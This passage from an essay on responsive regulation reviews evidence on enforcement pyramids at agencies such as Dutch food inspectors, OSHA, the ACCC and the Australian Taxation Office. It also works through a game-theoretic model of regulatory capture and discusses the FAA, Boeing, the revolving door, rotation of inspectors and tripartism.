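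This result was awkward for Ayres and Braithwaite, who wanted unions to have more power over enforcement. They replied that the causation might run the other way, because workers complain more where enforcement is failing. They also argued that Scholz's measure of labour involvement, the number of complaints per worker to OSHA, reflected only a right to complain, which is so weak a form of participation that it is close to exclusion. Finally, they took up Scholz's own point that a group with no continuing role in enforcement has a strong reason to demand the harshest response when it gets a chance, since it can't count on another.

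The reply is reasonable, but Ayres and Braithwaite accept Scholz's finding about cooperation and question his finding about labour, although both come from the same comparison of states and reverse causation could affect either. *Can government facilitate cooperation?*, a later article on OSHA, also gives a reason why complaints might help. A manager whose plant is inspected because of a complaint learns that the workers don't trust its safety arrangements, which could lead the two sides to cooperate even if the inspector imposes no penalty.

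### Whether inspectors escalate as prescribed

By 2006, the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority, which inspects restaurants and food shops, had made responsive regulation a principle of its enforcement policy. Its motto was to be tough where necessary and gentle where possible. *‘Vis ruikt nou eenmaal zo’* (Mascini and van Wijk 2008) reports on the first half of a study of the agency, in which Eelco van Wijk accompanied 17 inspectors on visits to 106 businesses. He asked the inspectors beforehand what they expected to find and how they planned to respond, and afterwards whether the visit had gone as expected. He also left a questionnaire with each business.

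An inspector who uses the pyramid has to judge whether a firm is willing to comply, and these inspectors disagreed about what firms are generally like. Eight of the 17 thought there were more bad businesses than good ones, four thought the opposite, and three thought the numbers were about equal. Some believed fines were the best way to get owners to comply, while others relied on building trust.

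These disagreements affected how inspectors acted. At a staff meeting, 23 inspectors from two teams said which measures they would take in the same written cases. For one case they gave eleven different answers, ranging from two warnings to more than €2,000 in fines. One team chose a fine in 86 per cent of cases and the other in 26 per cent. When the same teams inspected food stalls at opposite ends of a summer festival, one issued many fines and the other mostly gave advice.

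The teams also disagreed about whether restaurants could keep Peking duck outside the refrigerator. One team considered it perishable and took action, but the other refused to. When an inspector arrived at one Chinese restaurant, the owner asked which team he was from.

This is a serious problem for tit-for-tat. A firm can learn that cooperation is rewarded only if its treatment depends on how it behaves, and the restaurant owner had learned that his depended on which inspector came.

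Inspectors couldn't always use the approach they thought best. Some felt obliged to impose fines they expected to backfire. Others wanted to impose fines but held back because they thought the office that processed them would reject the evidence. One strict inspector avoided restaurants that sold Peking duck because the rules were too unclear. These observations come from 17 inspectors at one agency, and the cases at the staff meeting were hypothetical. The findings describe how inspectors behave and don't show whether kitchens became cleaner.

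Mascini and van Wijk cite similar evidence from other agencies. In a 2007 study, Henk van de Bunt and colleagues found that several Dutch regulators had put the pyramid into their policies but ignored offenders' attitudes and motives. The regulators set fines mainly by the seriousness and duration of the offence and the damage it caused. This may be fairer between firms, as Karen Yeung's objection to the pyramid suggests, but it isn't responsive regulation.

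American food inspectors seem to take more account of attitude. *Factors that affect what is written down on a retail food establishment inspection report* found that inspectors were more likely to record a violation if the manager seemed uncooperative. They were less likely to record one if the manager was willing to make changes, though only when the violation was not critical. This is close to what Ayres and Braithwaite recommend. But inspectors were also less likely to record a violation if they had known the manager for many years, which could reflect either well-founded trust or friendship.

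Politics can also change how tough an agency is, whatever the firms do. Ayres and Braithwaite counted no OSHA civil penalties of more than $100,000 under Presidents Nixon and Ford, four under Carter, none in Reagan's first term and 57 in his second. The Environmental Protection Agency's enforcement actions under the Clean Water Act fell to 27 per cent of their 1977 peak in 1982, but by 1984 had risen to 30 per cent above that peak. Ayres and Braithwaite used these figures to show that the Reagan years had not brought lasting deregulation. The figures also suggest that a polluter who behaved the same way in 1982 and 1984 would have faced quite different risks of enforcement.

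### Evidence that regulators simply like cooperating

Ayres and Braithwaite themselves thought that many regulators cooperate because they want a working life without conflict. Braithwaite's research on nursing homes suggested that some inspectors had left the industry for government because they wanted a job with fewer worries. Ton Wilthagen, cited by Mascini and van Wijk, found that Dutch labour inspectors did not always become tougher with firms they considered unwilling, because they dreaded the tense atmosphere that would follow.

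Keith Hawkins found a similar reluctance among labour inspectors, who prosecuted far less often over long-term health risks than over breaches that had caused an identifiable accident. The inspectors thought the health risks did more harm, but those cases were harder to prove and they didn't want to lose in court. An agency like this escalates enforcement where it expects to win, which may not be where firms are behaving worst.

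Officials can also become more accommodating just because they meet people. Robert Kagan studied the US agency that administered a freeze on wages and prices in 1971. Applicants who presented their case in person were twice as likely to get an accommodating answer as those who wrote in, whether they were small businesses, giant corporations or unions. Kagan thought that officials who met an applicant had to consider whether a decision was fair and what it would cost. That may have led to better decisions, but the officials were responding to the applicant's presence rather than to a record of compliance.

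None of this shows that cooperation makes firms comply, and Ayres and Braithwaite left open whether the cooperation came from repeated dealings or from capture. They thought the most common problem was likely to be failure to punish firms that cheat, because most agencies would overcome their reluctance to punish only when the cheating was extraordinary. Such an agency may have a pyramid in its policy documents but rarely go beyond the lowest levels.

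### How enforcement looks to firms

Nielsen and Parker tested the theory by asking businesses that had experienced Australian competition enforcement how they and the agency had responded to each other during an investigation. They distinguished tit-for-tat from a "restorative justice" version of responsive regulation, in which officials try to repair harm through dialogue and disapprove of the offence without rejecting the offender. They found little evidence of tit-for-tat in practice.

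This could mean that the agency didn't escalate and relax as the theory recommends, or that it did and firms didn't notice. Firms' perceptions are the right measure for explaining how firms react, but they are an imperfect guide to what officials did.

*Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority* (Mascini and van Wijk, 2009), a later article from the Dutch project, drew on observations, interviews and a survey and concluded that businesses tend to see inspectors as more coercive than the inspectors intend. One snack bar inspection was almost convivial until the owner was fined for exceeding a temperature limit and launched into a tirade about the agency and the rule of law. The owner of a pancake restaurant received mostly explanation and advice, along with one warning, but she wrote in the questionnaire that the visit had damaged her relationship with the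 whole agency, and her family filed a complaint.

An inspector at a fish restaurant chatted amiably and made allowances for the owner's circumstances, then mentioned a few small improvements at the end. The owner complained that inspectors always find something to moan about. When he said that her cold store stank, she answered that fish just smells like that. Her answer became the title of the 2008 article.

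John Braithwaite had seen the same sensitivity in nursing homes, where he and Toni Makkai described managers as "exquisitely sensitive to criticism". If firms notice one warning and forget that the rest of the visit was friendly, an agency that follows tit-for-tat perfectly may look hostile throughout. Mascini and van Wijk add that fines can start a vicious circle, in which a reluctant firm takes a fine as a sign of distrust, becomes less committed to the rules, breaks more of them and is fined again. They suggest that inspectors might sometimes do better by staying friendly to a resistant firm, but admit that firms could exploit this.

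Sometimes firms did not understand the inspector. A Turkish supermarket owner nodded while an inspector used gestures to explain how to store perishable food, and the inspector left satisfied. When van Wijk came back the next day for the questionnaire, he found that the owner spoke no Dutch and had changed nothing. Under the pyramid, the agency should now escalate, although the owner had never refused to comply. Ayres and Braithwaite recognised that firms often break rules because they don't know or understand them, and that a model in which firms weigh payoffs leaves this out.

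A penalty that the agency keeps in reserve and rarely mentions, as Ayres and Braithwaite advise, may still affect firms that never receive it. Mascini and van Wijk cite research by Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick, who found that the mere existence of a sanction system made people more calculating and less attentive to the common good. If businesses react the same way, the "benign big gun" could weaken the goodwill of firms that would have complied anyway.

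Allan Fels was well known for using the media as chairman of the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the successor to the Trade Practices Commission. Parker and Nielsen say opinion was sharply divided over whether his approach was desirable or effective. They argue that his critics and defenders each had a one-sided theory. One side believed in conflict and deterrence, and the other in cooperation and voluntary compliance. Only a minority of the businesses in their research saw the ACCC as a responsive regulator.

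Businesses can also have different opinions of different parts of the same agency. The ACCC's *Regulator Performance Framework (RPF) business stakeholder survey report 2019* (2019) reported strong results for product safety, where at least 48 per cent of respondents agreed that the agency was meeting each of its six performance measures. In another area of its work, 45 per cent disagreed that its actions were proportionate to the risk and 39 per cent agreed. A firm under investigation has reasons to consider an action disproportionate, so its opinion doesn't prove that the action was.

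### Whether firms behave better

Nielsen and Parker also looked at whether responsive enforcement had the effects that its supporters expect:

| What firms perceived | Effect on behaviour | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | A small amount of evidence | No evidence |
| Restorative justice | No evidence | Clearer evidence |

These results fit the idea that managers have both a calculating self, which responds to retaliation, and a law-abiding self, which responds to dialogue. They give less support to the claim that a single strategy can reach both. The better attitudes that came with dialogue did not bring better behaviour, so an agency that relies on dialogue may end up with firms that respect the law but break it about as often as before.

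Parker and Nielsen's research on the ACCC is more encouraging. They found that firms that saw the agency as a deterrent threat did somewhat more to manage compliance. When firms saw it as both strong and fair, their compliance management and attitudes both improved. This directly supports cooperation backed by sanctions, at least as firms perceive it. But the evidence comes from the firms themselves, and those with good compliance systems may think well of the regulator because they have had little trouble with it. A firm can also fix prices despite having a training programme and a compliance officer.

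American construction sites provide evidence that doesn't depend on opinions. The federal agency OSHA inspects them in 29 states, and state officials do so in the rest. Morantz, in *Construction Site Regulation and OSHA Decentralization*, found that state inspectors seemed to enforce construction rules less strictly. Repeat inspections of the same site or firm significantly reduced later violations only where OSHA did the inspecting. If repeated contact were enough to produce cooperation, violations should have fallen under both. The results suggest that firms change their behaviour when they expect the next inspector to be strict.

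This comparison also has weaknesses. States chose whether to run their own programmes, so those that did may differ from the others. A lenient inspector also records fewer violations to begin with, which leaves less room for the number to fall. Morantz's finding is compatible with Scholz's, because the agencies Scholz called cooperative were strict with the firms that deserved it.

Studies of how agencies express disapproval have produced conflicting results. Makkai and Braithwaite claimed that firms commit fewer offences when inspectors condemn the offence but still accept the offender, and more when they condemn both. According to Mascini and van Wijk, Botchkovar and Tittle (2005) argued that the original test had serious flaws, ran an improved one with Russian respondents, and found that neither approach reduced offending. Botchkovar and Tittle suggested that people may ignore anything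 positive once their actions have been condemned. This matches how the Dutch restaurant owners reacted, though the Russian study surveyed individuals rather than companies that are inspected every year.

There is less evidence about self-regulation, the base of Ayres and Braithwaite's second pyramid. Ayres and Braithwaite show that private inspectors can do much more inspecting than government inspectors. In 1968, the US National Association of Securities Dealers inspected 45 per cent of its members. The next year, government inspectors inspected 5.5 per cent of the dealers who weren't members. At an Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, three inspectors from headquarters came unannounced twice a year and stayed for more than a week, while the government sent one inspector for one day a year.

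These figures show how much inspecting the firms did, but not what happened to the problems the inspectors found. Ayres and Braithwaite accepted that companies may be better able than the state to regulate their own conduct, but no more willing. They expected firms left to themselves to fix problems when this saved money or cost nothing, and sometimes when it paid off in the long run, but to ignore more expensive recommendations. They therefore wanted the state to be able to enforce a firm's own rules against it.

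Gezelius (2019), in *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement*, suggests a reason why results vary so much. His argument is theoretical and draws on earlier studies of compliance. He hypothesises that tit-for-tat works best when the regulated community supports the content of the law, accepts the authority of those who made it, and sees the kinds of conduct the law condemns as blameworthy.

The English fishing quotas fail on the first of these, and a fisherman fined for landing fish instead of discarding them is likely to see the fine as an injustice, not as fair retaliation for cheating. Gezelius concludes that governments need institutions that can bring the law and public morality closer together, and that this also requires more competent inspectors. His hypothesis would explain why the same pyramid might work for workplace injuries and fail for fishing, but testing it would require comparing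 similar agencies in different communities.

### The Australian Taxation Office

The best-known adopter of responsive regulation is the Australian Taxation Office, which introduced its Compliance Model in 1998, when the government was preparing a new goods-and-services tax and was worried about cash transactions and aggressive tax avoidance. Valerie Braithwaite (2007), in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, says the office needed the public's cooperation for one of the largest tax reforms in Australian history. Tax authorities in Britain, New Zealand, Indonesia, Timor-Leste and Pennsylvania adapted the model. *Applications of Responsive Regulatory Theory in Australia and Overseas* (Ivec and Braithwaite, 2015) updates a catalogue of places and fields where regulators have used the theory.

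The office kept its traditional tools, from on-the-spot enquiries and audits to prosecution and prison, and put education and dialogue beneath them. It also asked its officers to consider how far a taxpayer accepted responsibility and was prepared to make amends, as well as the seriousness of the offence and the revenue at risk. Officers were to reduce the punishment for taxpayers who tried to put things right.

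This is difficult for an organisation that processes millions of tax returns. Valerie Braithwaite accepts that fixed rules work well for most returns because such rules are fast, consistent and easy to account for. She thinks responsive methods are more useful where the law is unclear or the taxpayer disputes it. The office therefore has to run two systems, and staff who are used to following rules have to exercise judgement. Jenny Job and two colleagues, who helped to introduce the model in Australia, New Zealand and Timor-Leste, described pressure to reinterpret its core ideas to fit existing practices.

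Vivienne Waller's study found problems with tax officers' visits to used-car dealers. The official purpose was to check business registration details and build a cooperative relationship with small businesses, but the officers weren't sure whether they should also look for suspicious behaviour. The dealers didn't believe the official explanation, because the government already had the information the officers asked for. Some visits did arouse suspicion, and the tax office took action. Waller asked what good could come of a process that claims to do one thing and does another.

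The visits belonged near the base of the pyramid, where the office was meant to earn trust before it needed to threaten anyone. But for a dealer who ended up under investigation, the friendly visit was the start of the enforcement action, and he would have good reason to be less open with the next officer. An agency that also uses such visits to collect evidence can lose the trust they were meant to build. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that inspectors learn more when they are friendly, but this depends on firms not seeing a friendly visit as the start of enforcement.

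Other research on Australian taxpayers deals mainly with their attitudes. Eliza Ahmed and Valerie Braithwaite studied people repaying government student loans through the tax system. Those who were dissatisfied with their education and critical of the scheme were less willing to repay, and people less willing to repay tended to evade more tax. Belief in cooperation and in the tax system seemed to keep some of them from evading. Valerie Braithwaite and two colleagues compared the general population with people whom the tax office had pursued over mass-marketed avoidance schemes. They concluded that offenders have a side that thinks morally, a side that feels oppressed and a side that tries to take control, and that a regulator has to work out how to bring out the moral side.

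These studies support the view that resentment is associated with evasion. They don't show that the Compliance Model made people pay more tax, and it would be hard to tell from revenue alone, because the tax office introduced the model shortly before a major new tax. A better test would give the responsive treatment to some taxpayers and the usual treatment to similar ones, then compare what each group paid. Valerie Braithwaite describes the research as explaining why a tax office might want to be responsive and how hard it is to become so.

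## How a close regulator is captured

Ayres and Braithwaite tried to separate useful cooperation from capture by adding capture to Scholz's pollution game, in which the agency cares only about the tons of sulphur removed. In their version, the more the firm spends on lobbying, the more weight the agency gives to the firm's interests. Lobbying here includes writing submissions, making friends with officials and paying bribes.

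The capture weight, α, measures this on a scale from 0 to 1:

captured payoff = α × (firm's payoff) + (1 − α) × (agency's own payoff)

At α = 0, the agency ignores the firm's interests, as in the original game. At α = 1, its officials want exactly what the firm wants and believe that "what is good for GM is good for America".

### The two thresholds

Ayres and Braithwaite put both sides' payoffs into money and assume that the firm and the agency face the same four numbers:

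- T, for temptation, is what a player gets by defecting while the other cooperates.
- R, for reward, is what each gets when both cooperate.
- P, for punishment, is what each gets when both defect.
- S, for sucker, is what a player gets by cooperating while the other defects.

The firm defects by cheating, and the agency defects by insisting on the letter of the law. Each player's highest payoff is T, for defecting while the other cooperates, followed by R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, and S for cooperating while the other defects. Two cooperators also get more in total than a defector and a cooperator, so 2R is larger than T + S.

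Capture doesn't change R, the payoff when both sides cooperate, or P, the payoff when neither does. The firm and the agency get the same amount in those cases, and the average of two equal numbers is the same number. Capture changes the payoffs only when one side exploits the other.

If the firm cheats and the agency tolerates it, the agency gets S and the firm gets T, so the captured agency values the outcome at αT + (1 − α)S. If the agency punishes the firm, it gets P. It therefore stops punishing cheats when αT + (1 − α)S is more than P, which happens when α is above (P − S)/(T − S).

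Now suppose the firm complies. If the agency still insists on the letter of the law, it gets T and the firm gets S, so a captured agency values this outcome at αS + (1 − α)T. If it cooperates, it gets R. It therefore stops harassing compliant firms when α is above (T − R)/(T − S). This threshold is always below one half because 2R is larger than T + S, which makes T − R less than half of T − S.

For example, let T = 10, R = 7, P = 6 and S = 0. The agency stops harassing firms that comply when capture reaches 3/10, and stops punishing firms that cheat when it reaches 6/10. Total welfare is the firm's payoff plus the agency's uncaptured payoff, which represents everyone else's interests.

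| Capture weight α | If the firm complies, the agency | If the firm cheats, the agency | So the firm | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | insists on the letter of the law | punishes | cheats | 12 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | cooperates | punishes | complies | 14 |
| Above 0.6 | cooperates | tolerates it | cheats | 10 |

The table describes a firm and an agency that don't expect to meet often enough for tit-for-tat to work. With these payoffs, tit-for-tat needs a discount factor of at least 0.75. Below that, a moderately captured agency does better for society than an incorruptible one. The captured agency doesn't exploit firms that comply, so firms have a reason to comply, but it still punishes those that don't. Ayres and Braithwaite call this efficient capture.

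Capture is harmful when it stops the agency from punishing cheats, and how harmful it is depends on whether the firm and the agency were already cooperating. If they were, tolerating cheating reduces total welfare from 14 to 10, which Ayres and Braithwaite call inefficient capture. If they were hostile to each other, total welfare falls from 12 to 10. This is called "zero-sum capture", which is a little misleading because the firm gains 4 and everyone else loses 6. Total welfare could even rise if mutual hostility were harmful enough. With P = 4, total welfare is only 8 under hostility but still 10 when cheating is tolerated. Ayres and Braithwaite would still object, because cheats would gain an advantage over honest firms by harming the people who breathe the pollution.

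Efficient capture also requires the agency to see what the firm has done before it responds, as Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge in their notes. If the agency notices cheating with probability q, a firm that cheats a cooperative agency expects a payoff of 6q + 10(1 − q), compared with 7 for complying. The firm will therefore comply only if q is at least 0.75, and the more an agency relaxes, the better its detection has to be. If the agency noticed half of all cheating, firms would cheat and total welfare would average 11, compared with 12 if the agency treated every firm as a cheat.

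### When the safe range disappears

The gap between 0.3 and 0.6 depends on the payoffs in the example. If the payoffs are equally spaced, with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, both thresholds equal one third. The agency then stops harassing firms that comply at the same level of capture at which it stops punishing firms that cheat, so no amount of capture is efficient.

Scholz's pollution game works this way. Whether the firm complies or cheats, strict enforcement removes 25 more tons of sulphur and costs the firm $2m more. So an agency that cares enough about the firm's $2m to overlook a missing scrubber will also overlook the cheating, whatever value it places on removing a ton of sulphur.

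A safe range exists only if P − S is larger than T − R, meaning the agency loses more by letting a cheat go than it gains by harassing a firm that complies. This is plausible where cheating does a lot of damage and enforcing technicalities achieves little. But if P were 2 in the first example, the agency would stop punishing cheats at α = 0.2, before it stopped harassing compliant firms at 0.3. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that either threshold can come first.

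The safe range helps only if the firm stops lobbying within it. A firm facing a hostile agency gains R − P by lobbying until the agency stops harassing it, and T − P by lobbying until the agency tolerates cheating. In the example, these gains are 1 and 4. The firm will stop at 0.3 only if reaching 0.3 costs less than 1 and going from 0.3 to 0.6 costs more than 3. The second stretch must therefore cost over three times as much as the first, although it is the same length. If lobbying had a constant price, the firm would either lobby until capture became harmful or not lobby at all.

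Ayres and Braithwaite expect capture to become harder as it goes further, since it is presumably easier to persuade officials to be reasonable to a firm that complies than to do nothing while it cheats. They would like training and professional norms to widen this difference, so that officials disapprove of colleagues who harass honest firms and of those who let cheats go. If such disapproval lowers an official's payoff by 2 in either case, the agency stops harassing firms at α = 0.1 and continues to punish cheats until α reaches 0.8.

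This is a sensible idea, but it works only if the norms also withstand lobbying. Officials learn what counts as reasonable partly from the firms they deal with, so an office that has grown sympathetic to its industry may come to see a tough colleague as unreasonable. Disapproval is fixed in the model, but a firm would want to change it.

### Whether efficient capture is really capture

Capture can raise welfare in this model because the agency starts out with no concern for the firm's costs. The firm is part of society, so an agency that takes some account of it comes closer to maximising total welfare, and at α = 0.5 it does so exactly. *Overcoming Barriers to Better Regulation* (1993), a review essay on the book in *Law & Social Inquiry*, likewise describes the firm as forcing the agency to consider costs that it may have disregarded.

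The benefit therefore depends on the agency having disregarded those costs, which some laws don't allow. British law, for example, has required mine owners to do what is "reasonably practicable" for safety. In a 1949 case that Ayres and Braithwaite quote, Lord Justice Asquith said that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and is excused only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. An agency that enforces this standard already counts the firm's costs, so capture would make it count them twice.

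Efficient capture also requires an agency that is tempted to harass compliant firms, and Ayres and Braithwaite doubt that many agencies are. They say in a note that mutual hostility is too rare for zero-sum capture ever to become more widespread than inefficient capture. Efficient capture also starts from mutual hostility, so by the same reasoning there can't be many opportunities for it today, though it may have been more important in the past. If the main problem now is failure to punish cheats, as Ayres and Braithwaite believe, more sympathy for firms would make it worse.

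The legal scholar Dorit Reiss (2012), in *The Benefits of Capture*, goes further than they do and argues that the word "capture" prejudges close relationships between agencies and firms. Research that warns against capture and research that recommends collaboration describe much the same behaviour. Reiss considers three possible differences. Supporters of collaboration usually want other groups involved, imagine the agency as at least an equal partner, and expect good results. She finds the involvement of other groups the clearest difference, though she doubts that a suitable group always exists. An industry's influence is a matter of degree, and results are known only in hindsight. She thinks it unfair to encourage an agency to collaborate and then accuse it of capture when things go badly.

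Reiss's main example is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates air safety in the United States. Since 1975, it has waived sanctions for airlines and their staff in return for reports of safety problems, and between 1990 and 2009 it made such agreements with 73 carriers. In 2001, it guaranteed that it would neither use the reports to punish anyone nor release them to the public. One researcher estimated that the programmes had generated about 900,000 reports, and showed that they influenced the FAA's safety directives. A cynic could say the airlines had obtained permission to break the rules. Reiss points out that fatal accidents have become much rarer since the 1960s, but she doesn't claim that the reporting programmes caused this.

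In 2007, investigators found that many of Southwest Airlines' planes violated an FAA safety directive and that some had fatigue cracks. An FAA inspector had apparently warned about the cracks in 2003. The agency did not act because its principal maintenance inspector was close to the airline's senior managers, and FAA staff even told the airline when inspections were coming.

Reiss uses such cases to show that closeness can turn out well or badly, and she calls for research on what makes the difference. Her article, as she says, contains no new data. But the model suggests a test that can be applied before the results are known, which is whether the agency still acts against a firm it knows is cheating. The reporting programmes pass because the waiver normally covers firms that come forward, and excludes criminal behaviour and problems disclosed just before an inspection. The Southwest inspector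 failed it years before anyone could know whether a plane would crash. Applying the test requires knowing what officials knew, though, and the FAA had an inspector's warning for about four years before the violations became public.

### Capture without lobbying

In the model, capture always costs the firm money. Ayres and Braithwaite admit that it may cost nothing, partly because officials dislike conflict. Suppose an agency has no sympathy for the firm, but the unpleasantness of strict enforcement lowers its inspectors' payoff by c. With the payoffs from the example, harassing a firm that complies is worth 10 − c, compared with 7 for cooperating, and punishing a cheat is worth 6 − c, compared with 0 for letting it go. If c is between 3 and 6, the inspectors behave like an efficiently captured agency. If c is above 6, they let cheats go.

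Dislike of conflict adds to the effect of sympathy. At α = 0.4, an agency that didn't mind conflict would still punish cheats. But it now values tolerating a cheat at 4, so an unpleasantness of just over 2 is enough to stop it from punishing. An agency with only a little sympathy and a little dislike of conflict can therefore become harmfully captured. Firms dislike conflict too, and Ayres and Braithwaite note that executives sometimes avoid a confrontation by complying with a demand they consider unreasonable.

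The wider culture can have a similar effect. Ayres and Braithwaite cite the Marxist thinker Antonio Gramsci for the idea that capitalism leads all citizens to identify their interests with those of business. They also suggest, more practically, that officials may notice that people who think this way do well. Neither process requires the firm to lobby. This influence is plausible but hard to test, because an official who has absorbed a view from society will sincerely regard it as his own judgement.

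If an inspector won't give way, the firm can also approach the inspector's supervisor, then the head of the agency, and ultimately the politicians in charge of it. The value of α that decides a case may therefore be that of someone who has never seen the plant.

A legislature can itself create the problem by giving an agency conflicting duties. The US Minerals Management Service regulated offshore oil drilling and also collected royalties from the companies that drilled, which made it an important source of government revenue. Investigators found that some of its staff had accepted meals, drinks and lodging from companies and let them change bids after winning. The agency looked like a clear case of capture even before the 2010 spill at a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico, when critics also blamed it for lax permits, but Reiss cites a detailed study by Christopher Carrigan that traces many of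 its problems to its conflicting roles. An agency that depends on an industry for revenue has a reason to care about that industry's prosperity, even if rules stop its staff from accepting gifts.

### The revolving door

Unlike a bribe, the hope of a job in the industry can influence an official without an agreement that a whistleblower could expose, because the official can see whom the firms hire.

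Makkai and Braithwaite (1992), in *In and Out of the Revolving Door*, examined both past jobs in the industry and hopes of future ones among Australian nursing home inspectors. They found that capture was not a single attitude but three, which the data showed to be distinct. An inspector might identify with the industry, sympathise with the particular problems that homes had in meeting standards, or simply not be tough. Each of these had a different relationship to inspectors' careers:

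| Form of capture | Career factor that predicted it |
|---|---|
| Identification with the industry | Hoping to work in the industry |
| Sympathy with firms' problems | Hoping to work in the industry |
| Lack of toughness | Past experience as a senior manager in the industry |

Most revolving-door rules cover people who have already moved between regulator and industry, but two of the three forms of capture depended on what inspectors hoped to do next, which is much harder for an agency to check than their past jobs.

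Neither these attitudes nor the career factors did much to explain how tough inspectors were in practice. Makkai and Braithwaite concluded that capture depends on the situation and is not a lasting trait determined by a person's career, and they called restrictions on hiring from or to the industry a flawed policy. In terms of the model, inspectors may differ in α without crossing a threshold that would change what they do. Supervisors who decide the cases, or shared standards that leave little room for attitudes, could also hide an effect. Nursing home inspectors may also differ from regulators who can expect much larger salaries in the industry they oversee.

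The study's most worrying finding is that tougher inspectors were more likely to leave the agency over time. This could make an agency softer without anyone changing their mind. If an agency hired tough and soft inspectors in equal numbers, and a fifth of the tough ones and a tenth of the soft ones left each year, tough inspectors would eventually make up only a third of the staff. Those departure rates are invented, but the mechanism requires no lobbying or favours, and a ban on hiring from the industry would not stop it. An agency could slow it by finding out why its toughest inspectors leave.

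### Depending on the firm's information

An agency with no sympathy for a firm can still fail to punish it for cheating because it wrongly believes the firm is complying. Such an agency, with α = 0, behaves the same way as one with α = 1. Ayres and Braithwaite note that their model assumes the agency knows what its decisions achieve, whereas in practice firms can deliberately complicate matters, conceal evidence or lie. In 2010, the acting inspector general responsible for the Minerals Management Service complained that the agency relied heavily on companies to report accurately on their own operations, production and royalties.

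Boeing's 737 MAX is an example of such dependence. The FAA has long allowed employees of aircraft manufacturers to do certification work on its behalf, because they understand the designs and because it doesn't have enough engineers to do it all itself. Boeing's staff did much of this work on the MAX. The aircraft had new flight-control software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down in response to a single sensor. Boeing made the software considerably more powerful during development, and some of the FAA officials evaluating the aircraft did not learn of this. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after faulty sensor readings triggered the software, and 346 people died.

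In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, and that pilots' manuals had therefore not mentioned it. A jury later acquitted the only pilot charged. A US House committee that investigated the crashes criticised FAA managers for overruling their own technical experts in Boeing's favour, so sympathy probably played some part. But even an FAA official with no sympathy for Boeing would have had the wrong description of the software, and firmer norms about punishing cheats don't help officials who don't know about the cheating.

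Delegation can also leave officials less able to check the industry's work. A coal mine inspector who distrusts a safety director can look at the roof, but an official who distrusts an engineer's analysis of flight software has to redo much of it, and the people best able to do so may work for the manufacturer. Congress strengthened the FAA's control over delegation in 2020 but didn't end the practice. Without delegation, the agency would have needed far more specialists and would have had to recruit them largely from the industry.

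### The price of rotation

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, where they see the same managers and operators every working day. It has long limited each posting to seven years so that inspectors don't grow too attached to a plant. But this means an inspector leaves when she knows the plant best, and her successor has to learn its layout, its recurring faults and which of its managers are candid.

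Rotation also affects the incentives to cooperate. Suppose a firm treats each new inspector as a fresh start, values next year's dollar at 95 cents, and sees a one-in-seven chance each year that its inspector will leave. Its discount factor is then 0.95 × 6/7, or about 0.81, which is high enough for tit-for-tat to work both in Scholz's game and in the example above. If inspectors stayed only two years on average, it would be about 0.48, which is too low for either. A seven-year limit therefore preserves most of the incentive, though if the departure date is fixed, the incentive weakens as the date approaches because the firm knows the inspector won't be there to retaliate.

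The firm may instead see itself as dealing with the agency. If inspectors pass on good records and their successors honour earlier understandings, cooperation can continue after an inspector moves on, and rotation does less harm than Ayres and Braithwaite feared. The arrangement about the scrubber would survive if it were in the file, but not if it rested on a conversation between two people who trusted each other. Such informal arrangements are also the hardest for anyone else to check.

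Rotation limits how long an inspector and a manager know each other, so it should help most against the kind of friendship that protected Southwest. It does little about the other routes to capture. A new inspector may dislike conflict as much as the old one, hope for the same job and depend on the same company's data. On a technical subject, she may depend on that data more than her predecessor did, because she hasn't yet learned where it tends to be wrong.

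## How tripartism is meant to prevent capture

Unlike rotation, tripartism leaves the relationships between inspectors and firms in place and brings in someone else to watch them. Ayres and Braithwaite define it by what the state grants to a public-interest group:

- access, for the group and all its members, to all the information that the regulator has
- a seat at the table when the firm and the agency make a deal
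- the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute under the law

The group's access to information, seat at the negotiations and right to sue depend on each other. Without the regulator's information, the group can't tell whether an official is being reasonable or letting a firm get away with cheating. Without a seat, it hears about a bad deal only afterwards. Without the right to sue, it could make its case in the meeting, but the firm and the agency could safely ignore it.

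In a factory with a union, for example, an elected safety representative would walk round with the inspector, ask questions at the closing meeting and receive copies of the report and any follow-up letters. If the inspector found a dangerous machine and did nothing, the representative could bring the case the inspector should have brought.

Robert Axelrod simulated a weaker remedy, in which players punish anyone who fails to punish a cheat, and found that it could make compliance much more stable. A group could do something similar by exposing lax officials. Ayres and Braithwaite go further and let the group act against the firm itself. England relied heavily on this kind of private enforcement in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries, through prosecutions on the state's behalf known as qui tam suits. The US Congress later revived these suits to catch contractors who defraud the government.

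### Choosing the group

In the simplest version of tripartism, the state or a council of public-interest groups picks one group for each regulatory law, and that group elects its representative. Ayres and Braithwaite prefer a single seat because it keeps decisions quick and makes real conversation among the three parties more likely. They propose this only for enforcing rules a legislature has already settled, and accept that one group would be too narrow a basis for writing new ones.

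Ayres and Braithwaite refuse to say in advance what the public interest is or who speaks for it. The legal scholar Errol Meidinger had argued that no objective standard separates public interests from private ones, since people often come to public causes through concerns of their own. Ayres and Braithwaite want democratic argument to settle what the public interest requires, so they ask instead which group is best able to contest the interest that a particular law protects.

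A group can do this for selfish reasons. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that the car rental firms' association might be the right group for a law on car quality, and that flour millers might know most about a cosy arrangement that keeps wheat prices up. Ross Cheit, who studied how safety standards are set in the United States, found insurers pushing for tough standards to control their losses.

Ayres and Braithwaite assume that most regulatory laws have a suitable group, because a law that threatens business is unlikely to pass unless some group has pushed for it. They concede that corporate tax may be an exception, since governments introduce taxes to meet their own needs. A group may also side with the firms. Australian car workers' unions joined carmakers in securing high tariffs at consumers' expense, though the same unions might be the obvious choice to enforce factory safety rules. This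 is a good reason to choose the group separately for each law.

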